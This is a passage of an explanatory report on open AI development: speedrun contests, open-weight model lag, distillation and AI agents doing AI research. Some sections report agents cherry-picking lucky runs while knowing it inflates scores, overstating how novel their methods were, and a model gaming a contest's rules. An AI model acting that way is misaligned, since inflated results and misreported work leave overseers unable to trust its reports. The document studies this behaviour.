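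Muon went from a contest on a tiny model to use in a very large one in about nine months, with the help of Moonshot, a company that could afford to test it at scale. How much it helped is less certain. In Moonshot's tests, Muon needed only about half as much compute as AdamW, the usual optimizer. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned AdamW more carefully and found that Muon and similar optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. These results suggest that Muon's advantage shrinks with scale, although METR had suggested it might grow. Even a 10% saving is worth a lot on a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

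Companies with closed models rarely say which optimizer they use, so Muon's full influence is unknown. The speedrun has since added a separate track for optimizers, and Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 AI models on it.

### A speedrun for tables

Muon also transferred to models that make predictions from tables, such as a bank's customer records. Öztürk, Pfefferle and Hutter (2026) set up a similar contest for these models in *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*. The models train on artificial datasets and can then handle a new table without further training. Contestants use one Nvidia L40S processor and have to match the accuracy of a random forest, a standard method based on decision trees, across 38 real tasks.

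By mid-2026 the record had fallen from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold speed-up. Muon, the first improvement, cut the time to 54.41 minutes, with most of its settings copied from the language contest. It also reduced the number of training datasets the model needed by 43%. A package of changes then produced the largest gain, making training 5.4 times as fast. Öztürk and colleagues attribute most of this gain to a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, and a more efficient attention routine. Both techniques were already familiar but missing from the starting program, so much of this speed-up, too, came from adopting known methods. An AI-driven search with human help set the latest record, cutting the time from 2.15 minutes to 0.92.

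A contest with a fixed target may reward tricks that stop helping once the model reaches the target. To check, Öztürk and colleagues let the record-holding model train for about 71 minutes, roughly as long as the original had needed. The model scored about 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.807 for the original and 0.829 for a leading model of the same type. The improvements carried over to longer training, at least for a model of this size.

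### What the speedrun records leave out

The language contest's records cover only successful attempts. The 2025 account recommends trying many ideas and says the best way to have a good one is to have 20 bad ones first. If that ratio were typical, the 77 records would imply about 1,500 failures. Contestants have no leaderboard for failures, so they may repeat one another's mistakes. Nobody has recorded the total compute or working hours either, which rules out a proper estimate of the returns to research.

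Many of the gains are also small. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists 72 records after the 21st, 37 of which cut the time by 1% or less. When the organisers retimed the 21st record with a new procedure and a newer version of PyTorch, the same method took 2.7% longer. Comparing each new entry with the previous record on the same machine reduces this problem, but the total speedup over many records still depends partly on the timing procedure and software version.

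A contest on one small model can also miss inventions that help mainly at scale. A member of Gundlach's team who analysed the speedrun's improvements found no clear example of one, but did find similar gains when the organisers applied the methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so most of the speed-up was not specific to the smallest size. That model is still tiny by current standards, and Jordan expected some of the tricks not to scale.

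### From 86 seconds to 6.7

After METR's analysis, contestants cut the time from 86 seconds to 39.9. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg published a method that takes 6.7 seconds, about 400 times as fast as the original 45 minutes. This change alone brought a larger speed-up than all the other records since January 2025 combined.

The method uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of the training data. The table lists the tokens that most often followed a given sequence. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The test data include passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only one to five times in the table's source text, and most likely never in the part the model trains on. On such passages, a model has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 without hints and 0.03 to 0.19 with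 them. Most of the benefit comes from more ordinary repeated text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

A calculation shows why this saves so much time. Suppose a briefly trained model has an average loss of 4.0, and hints reduce the loss to 0.4 on a fifth of the tokens. The average loss then falls to 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 3.28, which meets the target, although the model predicts the other four-fifths of the text no better than before.

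Brunborg's method extends public work by earlier contestants, who had given the model large tables of information about short token sequences. It also illustrates the narrowness Gelman warned about. A method can greatly improve the score by exploiting repetition in web text but may do little for someone who wants a model to reason about new material. Hints might also help larger models less, because those models already remember more rare text on their own. As the times get shorter, fixed overhead such as loading data takes up more of the total, so a record in seconds is a weaker measure of how efficiently a model learns.

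## Open-weight models: who contributes and how far behind they are

A company usually trains each of the best open-weight models in private and publishes the finished weights. Other people then use the model or adapt copies of it. These models rarely develop the way the NanoGPT speedrun does, where every record starts from the previous contestant's code.

### Outsiders rarely change the models

In *From OSS to Open Source AI*, Ye and Zhou (2026) compared 1,428,792 software projects on GitHub with 1,440,527 AI models on Hugging Face. They counted commits, public discussions (which GitHub calls issues) and the stars or likes users gave each one.

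| Activity per project | Software, mean | Models, mean | Software, median | Models, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 1,464 | 10.7 | 24 | 2 |
| Issues or discussions | 35.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stars or likes | 143 | 0.9 | 16 | 0 |

On average, the software projects had well over 100 times as much activity of each kind as the models. These averages overstate the difference because a few enormous projects dominate them. One GitHub project had about 72 million commits, which raised the software average by about 50 commits. The typical software project had only 12 times as many commits as the typical model.

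Commits also mean something different on the two sites. A company may work on a model for months and then upload it in one or two commits. If it shares its training code, that code usually goes on GitHub, where it would count as software.

In model repositories that belong to organisations, 79.55% of the people who made commits were members of the publishing organisation and 19.36% worked for Hugging Face, which leaves about one contributor in 90 from anywhere else. Ye and Zhou could not repeat the count on GitHub because it hides most membership lists. They cite an earlier study of company-owned software in which outsiders made 56.7% of the commits. The comparison is rough because one figure counts people and the other counts commits, but the difference is very large.

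Only 9% of the people discussing the models belonged to the publishing organisation. Of the messages, 40% were about problems using the model and 22% about how well it performed. On GitHub, by contrast, the most common subjects were bugs (43%) and suggested improvements (28%), which are more likely to lead to a change in the product.

### Why weights are hard to edit together

Git can keep both edits when two programmers change different lines of a program, but it cannot combine the results when two people train copies of the same model further, because each may change nearly all of the model's billions of numbers.

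Averaging the two sets of weights doesn't always work either. For example, a tiny model might multiply its input by one weight and then by another, with the goal of returning the input unchanged. One person's training might produce weights of 2 and 0.5, and another's 0.5 and 2. Both models work, but averaging them gives two weights of 1.25, which return about 1.56 times the input. Averaging works better when both copies start from the same weights and stay close to them, and many people share models merged this way.

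Ye and Zhou also interviewed ten people who had worked on both open software and open models. One pointed out that independent groups can't each take charge of a few layers of a Transformer, whereas Linux developers can divide the kernel's drivers among themselves. Others said that chance and small differences in equipment make training hard to repeat exactly, so a contributor may not be able to show that a change caused an improvement.

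Testing a change is also expensive. To test a new training method on a large model at full size, developers would have to train the model again. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. If an H100 processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, repeating the training would take about 4 million processor-hours, or roughly $8 million at $2 an hour. Developers therefore test most ideas on small models.

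An adapter avoids some of these problems. Its author leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds 16.8 million numbers. A common type of adapter adds two narrow matrices of 4,096 by 16, which hold about 131,000 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. People can train adapters cheaply and share them separately. But an adapter fits only the model it was trained for, so most of this work loses its value when a better base model comes out. Users on Hugging Face tend to move to newer models quickly.

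### Where people do work together

Datasets, software and tests can outlast any one model, and people collaborate on them more than on the models themselves. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects run by companies, research institutes, a national library and volunteers.

Much of the collaboration on data was indirect. BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, published a set of instructions and answers called Infinity Instruct, and within three months other developers had used it to train more than 130 models. People also collaborated directly on languages that commercial datasets cover poorly, because native speakers could write examples and correct mistakes.

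The National Library of Norway worked with Hugging Face to convert code from PyTorch to JAX, a rival library from Google. Developers at Ai2, an American non-profit institute, found and reported a fault in how PyTorch shuffled numbers. Outsiders contributed less to the programs that train large models. EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer group, said it rarely received outside changes to its training library because few people had the expertise.

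Almost everyone shared tests. EleutherAI's evaluation program lets developers run the same benchmarks in the same way. A developer at BAAI said it would be impossible for the institute to write all the benchmarks it needed. Public supercomputer centres in France and Poland provided computing time. BigScience, a project with more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations, trained its language model BLOOM at the French centre.

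Developers shared least in post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and reason. They regarded their methods as a competitive advantage and worked too quickly to coordinate with outsiders. Hugging Face was an exception. It gave start-ups an unfinished version of its SmolLM model and used their comments to improve the final one.

Releasing more than the weights sometimes helped the original developers too. Outside researchers found that certain tokens made language models malfunction, partly because those tokens almost never appeared in the training data. This explanation was easiest to check on models with public training data, such as Ai2's. Ai2 then used the finding to improve later models.

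Linåker and colleagues deliberately chose active projects and added several community-run ones, so these examples show what is possible, not how common it is. Marin, a newer project they describe, goes further by developing its models through public pull requests from the start. Even there, contributors review changes to the training code and plans but don't edit the weights.

### One training method in six laboratories

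Laboratories can build on one another's published methods without working together, as Moonshot did with Muon. Another well-documented example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in February 2024.

In this kind of training, a model answers a question and receives a reward, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes answers that did better than expected more likely. An older method, which OpenAI published in 2017, uses a second network to estimate what reward to expect, and that network is often as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The model answers each question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. An answer with reward rᵢ gets the score

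Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

DeepSeek first used GRPO on a small mathematics model. In January 2025 it used the method on a much larger model, R1-Zero. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Other laboratories soon modified GRPO.

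| Date | Laboratory | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | ByteDance and Tsinghua University, China | Skips questions on which every answer earns the same reward, because all the scores are then zero; lets unlikely tokens become likely faster |
| March 2025 | Sea AI Lab and two universities, Singapore | Removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions; stops treating long wrong answers leniently |
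| June 2025 | Mistral, France | Adopts several of these changes for its Magistral model |
| July 2025 | Alibaba, China | Limits changes to whole answers instead of single tokens, which makes training more stable for mixture-of-experts models |
| November 2025 | Ai2, United States | Combines changes from China and Singapore in its Olmo 3 models and publishes the data and code |

ByteDance's team could not reproduce DeepSeek's result with the published method alone. It applied plain GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and scored 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% from the same starting model. The team complained that DeepSeek's paper left out important details, so it developed its own changes to the method. With them it scored 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, and it then published its code and data.

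Alibaba's weights gave both companies a common starting point, but relying on one model can mislead researchers. In 2025 a group led from the University of Washington trained another Qwen model with random rewards, and its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for other open models. Some methods that seemed to work on Qwen may therefore have depended on something peculiar to it.

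These open improvements also followed a closed one. In September 2024 OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview without explaining how the model was trained. DeepSeek therefore knew that such a model was possible before it released its own. Closed companies could then use the method DeepSeek published.

### How to measure the lag

Researchers usually estimate how far behind open models are by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as the best open one. The lag is the time between their release dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight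 model, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows between releases, so the result depends on which days researchers count. Suppose every new open model is 60 days behind when it comes out, and a new one appears every 90 days. The lag then grows from 60 days at each release to 150 just before the next. A researcher who measured only on release days would report a lag of 60 days, while one who averaged over every day would report 105.

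The estimated lag also depends on how ties are counted. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. By that rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model when it came out in July 2024, whereas Raschka puts it 71 days behind.

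In a new estimate in May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January. The lag was six months if an open model had to score strictly higher to count as having caught up. The rise from three months to four may not be real, because the margin of error is wide and Epoch AI changed how it took the average.

The gap in scores is a check on these figures. In early 2026, the best open model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the strict estimate than to the headline figure.

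### Differences between skills

Some of the longest lags are in cybersecurity. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it did about as well as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The lag on the institute's tests had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

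AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the shorter lag may not last, since closed models made some of their largest gains in April 2026 and no open model had yet matched those gains. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

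By October, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Barry reports a lag of 6-7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This does not necessarily mean that open models had fallen further behind since July, because Epoch AI and the British institute use different tests.

The lag of open models varies in other areas too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind in a test on photographs of furniture assembly.

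### Private tests and unreleased models

Most of these estimates probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose, or overfit to a popular benchmark. In mid-2026, open models were about four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight benchmarks with private questions. The lag on both kinds had been growing since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

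Test-taking skill may not explain the whole difference. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to Chinese developers, so they use copies of the models on other companies' servers, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. Some of the private questions were also not fully private. OpenAI, for example, had access to questions from one mathematics benchmark, which could have inflated closed models' scores and made open models seem further behind. Even so, Epoch AI also thinks open developers probably do more to raise their scores on public tests than closed developers do.

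Release dates cause another error, because companies use new models internally before they release them and keep some private for commercial or safety reasons. Nobody outside the companies knows how long the delays are, but suppose a closed company waits four months to release a model and an open developer waits one. If an equally capable open model comes out four months after the closed one, its developer reached that level seven months after the closed company did.

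### Distillation from stronger models

Developers can also catch up by distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1. One based on Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47% when DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning instead.

DeepSeek allowed others to distil R1, but companies with closed models generally forbid customers to use the outputs to train competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese company, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its smaller models. Outsiders can't tell how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models.

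Distillation makes a short lag harder to interpret. If an open developer relied on it entirely, the lag would mainly reflect how long it took to collect closed models' answers and train on them. Closed research would then be driving the open models' progress, and if closed models stopped improving, the open ones would catch up and then stall.

### Less compute

Open developers often use much less compute than closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, about 11 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the capability index, close to GPT-5's 150.

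General progress in methods probably explains only part of that saving. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.5-fold in 173 days. Moonshot may have used unusually efficient methods or distilled other models, or its model may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. The GPT-5 figure is also speculative, and none of these numbers include the experiments before the final training run.

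Open models would probably lag even if openness had no disadvantages, because their developers have less compute. A company with a tenth of its rival's compute would probably fall behind whether or not it published its weights.

### Why a short lag says little about causes

A short lag between closed models and the open models that match them is good evidence that a secret advantage does not last long. OpenAI withheld the methods behind GPT-4 and o1-preview. By Epoch AI's measure, DeepSeek took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but its R1 model matched o1-preview in about four months. The lead may have shortened because of better published research, distillation or richer competitors.

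The lag is much weaker evidence that openness speeds up AI progress as a whole, because published research helps closed companies too. Suppose open and closed models both improve by 14 points a year and are four months apart. The lag could be four months whether half of that improvement came from shared research or none of it did. A growing lag also would not prove that sharing had stopped working, since closed companies might have bought more computers.

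Most of the companies behind leading open models worked in private and differed from closed companies mainly in what they released, so the comparison is also not really between open and closed development. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for.

That choice can change, as it did at Meta, which released Llama 3.1 405B openly in 2024 but kept the weights of Muse Spark, its leading model of April 2026, private. By then the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, it was slightly closer to the best closed models than Llama 3.1 had been at its own release. Open models therefore kept pace without Meta's best work, but only because other companies were willing to pay for training and release the weights.

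## AI agents as contributors to shared engineering

AI models now help improve the public methods people use to build them. They do this as agents, working in a loop of editing code, running an experiment, reading the result and choosing what to try next. By March 2026, an AI had produced the 72nd record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that human contributors had worked on for almost two years. Researchers can therefore compare what agents add with what people added.

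### The price of a 1% speed-up

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human contributor would make the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the human with a smaller budget and less with a larger one. The measure assumes that agents run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. If that stops being true, there will be no budget at which their improvements are equal, and the horizon will be undefined.

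To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the first 82 records. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together produced a 9.8% speed-up. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind every record and arrived at about 16 hours per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000, including computing costs, to improve on the 78th record, which was about 86 seconds. The horizon was $3,300 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, $2,300 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and zero for two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. At METR's rate, $3,300 of human work buys a speed-up of about 1.3%, and the full $10,000 would buy about 4%.

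The agents' own records showed more progress than this. Results vary by chance from one training run to the next, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps those with the best scores will keep some that were only lucky. If an agent tests 100 changes that have no real effect, and chance alone gives the results a standard deviation of 0.4%, the best of them will look about 1% faster. METR therefore took every solution that seemed to make progress and reran it at least 40 times, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

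Some of the real gains were of little use to anyone else. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two best agents, but those ideas produced only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change kept training until the loss touched the target. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way to load training data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the training steps. Much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would not help with other models.

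The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% improvement costs people only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The true cost is probably above $2,500, because METR left out the work behind the papers that contributors drew on and the time they spent discussing ideas. One contributor estimated that time at about 500 hours over a year. METR also tested only agents working alone, and a person who uses an agent well may do better than either would alone.

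### Nine days without the internet

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for AI research, ran a larger test on the speedrun's optimizer track. This track counts training steps instead of time, and contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight Nvidia H200 processors and no internet access. The agents had information that a better method existed but no description of it.

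They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the latest human entry, still awaiting approval, claimed 2,600. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days. The share of the gap it closed was

(3,290 − 2,726)/(3,290 − 2,600) = 564/690 = 81.7%

Opus 5 closed 53.6% of the gap, the open-weight model Kimi K3 closed 52.2%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%.

No run produced a fundamentally new method. The models mostly found similar ideas, all close to published ones, but differed in how well they tested them. The stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and returned to failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also found pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. Weaker models dropped ideas after a single bad run or a bug in their own code.

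Working offline also led Kimi K3 to repeat some earlier work. It adjusted the formula inside Muon so that all the patterns in an update had almost equal strength, then found that training got slightly worse. Jordan and his colleagues had already reported that making the strengths equal brought no benefit.

The ranking of closely matched models is unreliable. After a day, two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart, while Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5. Most of Fable 5's final lead came in the following week, when Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model. The strongest and weakest models were more than 200 steps apart after a day, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

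### What human submissions were worth to the agents

Three months earlier, Prime Intellect had let two agents, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, read the contest's public pull requests. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both better than the human record of 2,990 at the time.

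Both agents relied heavily on what people had posted. The best recipes included Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contributor, nilin, had published on GitHub. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could improve on the starting method.

GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, so its results give a rough idea of how much the shared work helped it. From a baseline of 3,290 steps, it saved 340 with access to human submissions and 56 without. The comparison is imperfect because the May agents used far more computing time, had to meet a different standard of proof, and received about 100 interventions from Prime Intellect's staff. But the failure of the novelty run also suggests that most of the May gains came from combining and tuning other people's ideas.

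Even an agent with no internet access benefits from openness, because it was trained on published research. But access to current work can narrow the range of approaches an agent tries. Prime Intellect suspected that its earlier agents had focused too much on existing pull requests, and found that cutting off internet access made models slightly more creative. TopCoder contestants also explored fewer approaches when they could read one another's code.

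### A method the models had not seen

Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can invent new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task built around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not been exposed to the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of processor time and had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one.

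GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and Owen and Bye credited it with only 15% after allowing for this. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, although they had noted in their logs that this would inflate their scores. They also exaggerated how new their methods were in their write-ups.

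Using a published idea still takes a good deal of work, for agents as well as people. Newer models were probably trained on the SDPO paper, but they still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. ByteDance's researchers similarly could not reproduce DeepSeek's results from its paper alone.

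The test covers only one invention and sets a high standard. Most research ideas fail, and SDPO is one that succeeded. Many human teams would probably also fall short with the same starting point and budget.

### Agents against 24 experts

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote eight new research problems, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data, and kept the details secret so that no model could train on them. They recruited human experts to attempt the same problems as the models. Every model and expert described experiments in words, and the same coding agent ran them. Differences in programming skill therefore mattered little, and the test measured how well each participant chose and interpreted experiments.

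Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 processor. At least two of the 24 experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt as the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

By this measure, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An expert's attempt cost $9,123, including salary, about 32 times the agent's average of $282 per run.

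The models have improved faster at saving compute than at reaching better results. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear sign of acceleration. Much of the recent progress has therefore been in how quickly the models reach results that a good researcher could also reach.

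Jaffe and Sherburn also had Fable 5 classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. A few days is a short time for either people or models to invent something.

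Real research also rarely comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts had the scores, so the second comparison favors them, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

An agent can beat an expert on a new problem and still add little to a mature public project. On TasteVal, everyone started from a weak solution and had at most five days. In METR's test, the agents started from a program that 38 contributors had already sped up about 30-fold, so the easy improvements were gone.

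The tasks also required different amounts of originality. Agents could do well on the speedrun and TasteVal by combining known techniques and checking the score often, whereas Epoch AI asked for something as good as a successful new method.

Some of the difference comes from the models' ages. Opus 4.8, the best agent in METR's test, closed only 39% of the gap on the optimizer track, less than half as much as Fable 5, so METR's horizons are probably out of date. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) found in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints. By 2026, Fable 5 could beat the public record by 7.6% in another contest, which involves training an image classifier as fast as possible. But according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, the model bent the rules so often that people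 had to regrade much of its work.

### Two thousand entries in eight weeks

Checking what agents produce has become a problem for the organisers of public contests. In OpenAI's Parameter Golf, participants trained the best language model they could in ten minutes on eight H100 processors. The model and its code had to fit into 16 megabytes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. The vast majority of participants mentioned using coding agents.

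Agents helped newcomers set up experiments and understand unfamiliar code. A sponsor also helped by providing $1 million of computing time. Many entries made small changes to the leading ones, so both good and bad ideas spread quickly. When an entry broke the rules and scored well, other participants' agents sometimes copied it and built on it.

On some days OpenAI received hundreds of entries, too many for its staff to read. It built a program based on Codex to flag entries for human review and reproduced every result on the record leaderboard. Participants made their own tools to check whether entries followed the rules.

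Agents also complicate one of the main rewards for open work, which Lerner and Tirole describe as the chance to signal one's skill. That signal is weaker if outsiders can't tell how much of the code an agent wrote, and OpenAI lists attribution among the problems it faced. Still, OpenAI wanted to find talented people through the contest and says it did.

### Twice as many pull requests

The best evidence on reviewers' workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept growing with use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month.

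The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. At those rates, a team that went from 100 pull requests a month to 200 would go from 89 reviewed by a person to 136, and from 11 with no human reviewer to 64. A larger share of human reviews were approvals without comment.

Developers did not undo a larger share of the changes, which suggests that quality did not decline. But a fault may stay in the code until someone notices it, and reviews also teach developers how the rest of the code works. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it did not limit its developers' use of AI tools. The gains were largest in newer repositories and barely visible in old ones, so long-lived projects such as Linux may benefit less.

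Other research finds that much of the extra code never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan. The number of new apps in four online marketplaces grew moderately, but total use of apps did not.

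Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified formula with that elasticity shows the effect. If output Y depends equally on AI effort A and human effort H, then

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (A) and human effort (H) both start at 1, raising A to 2.8 while H stays the same increases output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort could not increase it by more than 26%. That limit would rise if AI took over more of the work that people now do, including review.

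### Overloaded maintainers and AI reviewers

Open projects are more exposed than companies to poor proposals from agents, because anyone can send a pull request and nobody has to pay for the reviewer's time. Suppose a maintainer can review 20 proposals a week, receives 20, and finds ten worth accepting. If agents double the proposals to 40 without adding any good ones, only a quarter are worth accepting. The maintainer can still review only 20, so on average the project gains five improvements a week instead of ten.

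Some AI projects already show signs of less frequent review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines more than 2,000 public repositories from AI developers, where the share of pull requests with traces of AI use eventually reached 17%. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, the same rate as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower.

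That difference disappears if each contributor counts equally, so a small number of prolific people probably account for it. Contributors whom the study calls fleet operators had the lowest review rate, under 30%. Only about half of this group's pull requests received a review in early 2024, before agents were in common use, so AI is not the only reason for the lack of review.

In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data transfer program curl, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving too many false ones, many of them apparently written with AI. But a few months earlier, the project had fixed about 50 faults that a researcher found with AI analysis tools.

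Open source projects have responded to AI contributions with rules. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) draws on written AI policies from projects such as Jaeger, which helps developers trace faults, and Kornia, a computer vision library. It also cites a campaign to keep AI-written code out of the core of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. A ban is hard to enforce because maintainers often can't tell whether AI wrote a change.

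Research papers have created a similar backlog. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal review, limited each person to two submissions a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more insubstantial papers on narrow subjects. The limit does not restrict how many people can submit, and it delays good papers by productive researchers as well as weak papers.

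Checking is much easier when a computer can do most of it. In Prime Intellect's offline test, an agent that claimed a record had to train its model eight times from starting points it could not choose. A script it could not edit then accepted or rejected the claim based on the average loss. An AI monitor also inspected every run each hour, but Prime Intellect switched it off after hundreds of its reports showed no cheating. Few open projects can define success so precisely. A script can confirm that a change to NumPy passes its tests and runs faster, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the extra code is worth maintaining for years.

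## Can compounding engineering outpace biological cognition?

The claim that engineering can outpace biological cognition mixes three comparisons: whether technology changes faster than genes, whether an AI system can think better than one person, and whether AI systems can advance knowledge faster than humanity can with all the tools it has built up. The comparison with genes is easy to settle but has little bearing on AI, while the comparison with humanity matters most and is the hardest to test.

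### Tools change faster than genes

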